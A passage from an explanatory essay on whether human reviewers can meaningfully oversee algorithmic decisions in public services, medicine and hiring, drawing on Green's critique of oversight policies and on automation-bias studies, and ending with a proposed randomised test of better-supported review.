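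The university used the score only as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, with no cut-off, and experienced staff read the essays and recommendation letters themselves. A score presented as a recommendation to hurried staff might have much more influence. The two models' scores also differed mostly for applicants in the middle of the scale, few of whom get in, and some of the difference came from differences between one year's applicants and the next. But when Lee and colleagues looked separately at applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10, they found no effect there either.

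These results should reassure an applicant who worries that her place depends on which model the college happened to train. They do not show that the officers corrected anyone's score, because nobody can say who should have been admitted. The experiment also did not test whether a different officer would have made the same decision on her file.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks governments adopt policies that rely on human reviewers without evidence that the reviewers can do the job. He examined 41 of these policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that by assuming otherwise, the policies help agencies adopt faulty or controversial software. An agency that promises human review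 can satisfy its critics without fixing the software. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official who approved the output.

Green doesn't expect better screens or more training to solve this. He would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

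Agencies do offer the kind of reassurance that worries him. According to a public register of government algorithms, Avola, a program that supports caseworkers, decides nothing automatically, and the caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this "comforting but shaky", since caseworkers may defer to the program if they think it is just applying the law. This objection is about how caseworkers might behave and isn't backed by a count of what they did.

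Green's claim that human oversight makes the public trust bad software depends heavily on how well reviewers perform. If they caught most of the errors and changed few correct decisions, the public would be right to feel reassured.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest measurements of it, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

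| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnosis study, 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

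The mammogram experiment was also a harsh test. Few hospitals would buy software that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40, and because its first answers were all correct, it invited misplaced trust. Automation bias does much less damage when the software is rarely wrong. In a randomised trial, lung pathology software was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 12 observations in which adopting a wrong answer made a pathologist less accurate. That is one in ten of the software's errors, but only about one in 440 of all the observations.

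Experience helped the radiologists but didn't protect them. It also affects who benefits from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions improved less experienced doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases, but not specialists' diagnoses. The people who gain most from a machine's advice may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

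### Ignoring good advice

Reviewers can also fail by overruling software that is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how often the same people made this mistake and the opposite one, accepting wrong answers. They gave 16 exam-style questions to each of 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from CORA, a language-model assistant, and could change their own answers.

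After the 46 doctors saw CORA's answers, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of them improved. They corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 correct answers. They adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and CORA was wrong.

By this measure the software helped the doctors a lot, but a rule that requires human review assumes that doctors improve on the software's answers. The published counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, which is better than the doctors' final answers. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong one in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They were about three times as likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one as to reject a right answer, but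 by the formula above they needed to be seven times as likely to match CORA's accuracy.

Exam questions favour software, since the doctors couldn't examine or question a patient, and CORA's underlying model may have seen some of the questions in training. Even so, other trials in medicine have had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors who worked without it. Some of the doctors with access may have gained little because they never asked the model the right question, rather than because they rejected its answer.

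Outside medicine, people often use advice selectively. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed 55% of the recommendations whether or not the system was biased. If each decision was a choice between two people, they would have agreed with about half of the recommendations by chance. That would fit an early summary in which EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that participants largely ignored the advice, in line with their own preferences, such as considering some nationalities more reliable.

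In this experiment, the reviewers did not curb discrimination. The European Commission reports that participants made less gender-biased choices with the fair system, though their own prejudices still affected those choices. Replacing the software helped more than having a person oversee it, which supports Green's argument.

Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers at public employment agencies predictions of how long jobseekers would stay unemployed, to direct effort to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed both their beliefs and their behaviour, but not in the way the designers intended. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that in American courts, the first randomised field trial of a risk score, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on the main outcomes. That should calm the fear that judges will do whatever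 a score suggests, but it also means that the score had no detectable benefit.

### What changes the result

Whether reviewers correct the machine depends heavily on how much time they have. The benefits officer with 300 files to approve in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. Green, quoted in Hindi (2025), *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Even when the average workload is manageable, reviewers can fall behind at busy times, as Waymo's remote staff did during a power cut.

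Time is most useful to reviewers who can find information that the model doesn't have. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible child abuse see a risk score but also hear the caller. According to Lee and colleagues, a study by Cheng and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The workers' own decisions reduced the gap to 9%. This doesn't prove that they decided better about each child. But De-Arteaga and colleagues, who also studied a child welfare hotline, found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was miscalculated, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that reviewers can notice errors in real public work.

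Letting people depart from a score can also make outcomes worse. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's research on Kentucky, where a reform based recommended bail decisions on defendants' risk scores. Judges overrode the recommendation to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. An office that gives staff discretion therefore has to examine how they use it.

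Explanations help less reliably than we might expect. In the CORA experiment, doctors who thought a source supported a correct answer adopted it 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. The sources made both good and bad advice more persuasive. A better aid would make errors easier to spot, for example by showing a copy of the payslip beside the income the software read from it.

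Many designers want the reviewer to judge the case before she sees the score, so that the score can't shape her first impression. The evidence for this order is weaker than its popularity suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial, published that year by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors saw the software's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, and neither clearly beat the software alone. It is still useful for the reviewer to record her own view first, because otherwise the office can't tell whether she agreed with the software or deferred to it.

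Reviewers need to learn how their past decisions turned out, but they learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI system whose accuracy differed between tasks. People revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have according to probability theory. Suppose a reviewer believes that software is 90% accurate, as firmly as if she had seen it get nine of ten cases right. If it then gets only five of the next ten right, she should lower her estimate to 14 out of 20, or 70%. Someone who revised half as much would lower it only to 80%. People also carried their opinions from one task to another, so a program that is excellent at reading forms may get undeserved trust when it assesses hardship.

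Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, explain mathematically why it is hard for reviewers to learn when to trust the confidence that software reports. If a reviewer has five levels of confidence in her own judgement and the software reports ten, she may have to learn what to do in each of 50 combinations. The task is easier if the true chance that the answer is "yes" never falls when either her confidence in "yes" or the software's rises. She then has to learn only five thresholds for the software's confidence, one for each level of her own. But the proof assumes that she always finds out the correct answer, and lenders don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

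An office can supply some of the missing feedback by hiding test cases with known answers among the real files. Suppose it inserts 50 wrong outputs and 450 correct ones, and a reviewer reverses 20 of the wrong outputs and 9 of the correct ones. She catches 40% of errors and wrongly reverses 2% of correct decisions. That ratio of 20 is enough to improve software that is 90% accurate but not software that is 99% accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases in training. Warning reviewers about automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*), is probably not enough. The clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues tested had confirmed that a missing score meant nothing, but they still missed more treatments.

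A reviewer may also see an error and let it pass because disagreeing is risky. If she overrides a high risk score and a child comes to harm, she is responsible for the decision, whereas if she follows the score she can point to the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career, including where managers judge staff by how many cases they finish. One simple reform would be to ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements as well as for overrides, since reviewers who must explain only their disagreements can save work by agreeing.

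### Does bad review refute review?

Defenders of human review can say that most of these failures come from how the review was designed. An auditor given 84 seconds per company would miss fraud, but that wouldn't make financial auditing useless. Defenders can also question how closely the experiments resemble real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting reoffending. Where experts did something like their real job, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

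The child welfare research supports this reply, but the count covers only 13 studies, and the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were experts reading mammograms. Blaming the design can also become an excuse that no evidence could refute, if defenders decide that a reviewer was badly supported only after she fails. To avoid this, they have to say beforehand what good review requires and accept the result of a fair test.

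A benefits office could test whether reviewers correct the software more reliably under better conditions. It would randomly assign each file to one of two groups. Reviewers in the first group would work as they do now. Those in the second would have 20 minutes per file, record their own view before seeing the software's score, be allowed to telephone the claimant, and face no penalty for disagreeing with the software. A separate panel would then investigate a sample of files from both groups without knowing who had decided each one. Because every file already contains the software's answer, the office could also work out how well the software would have done alone, without letting it decide any claims.

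The defenders would be right about that office if the better-supported reviewers corrected more of the software's serious mistakes than they added. It wouldn't be enough for them to do better than the hurried reviewers, or better than people who had no software, which is all that many of the medical trials show. Where there is no correct answer, as in admissions, the office would have to test something else, such as whether reviewers act on relevant facts that weren't in the model's data.

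Green's proposal would require an agency to produce evidence of this kind before it adopts the software, and defenders of review have little reason to object. The cost of staffing is a harder problem. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each file can decide 21 files in a seven-hour day, so an office with 1,000 files a day would need 48 reviewers instead of four. An agency that bought the software to save on staff may therefore not want evidence that reviews of this length work.
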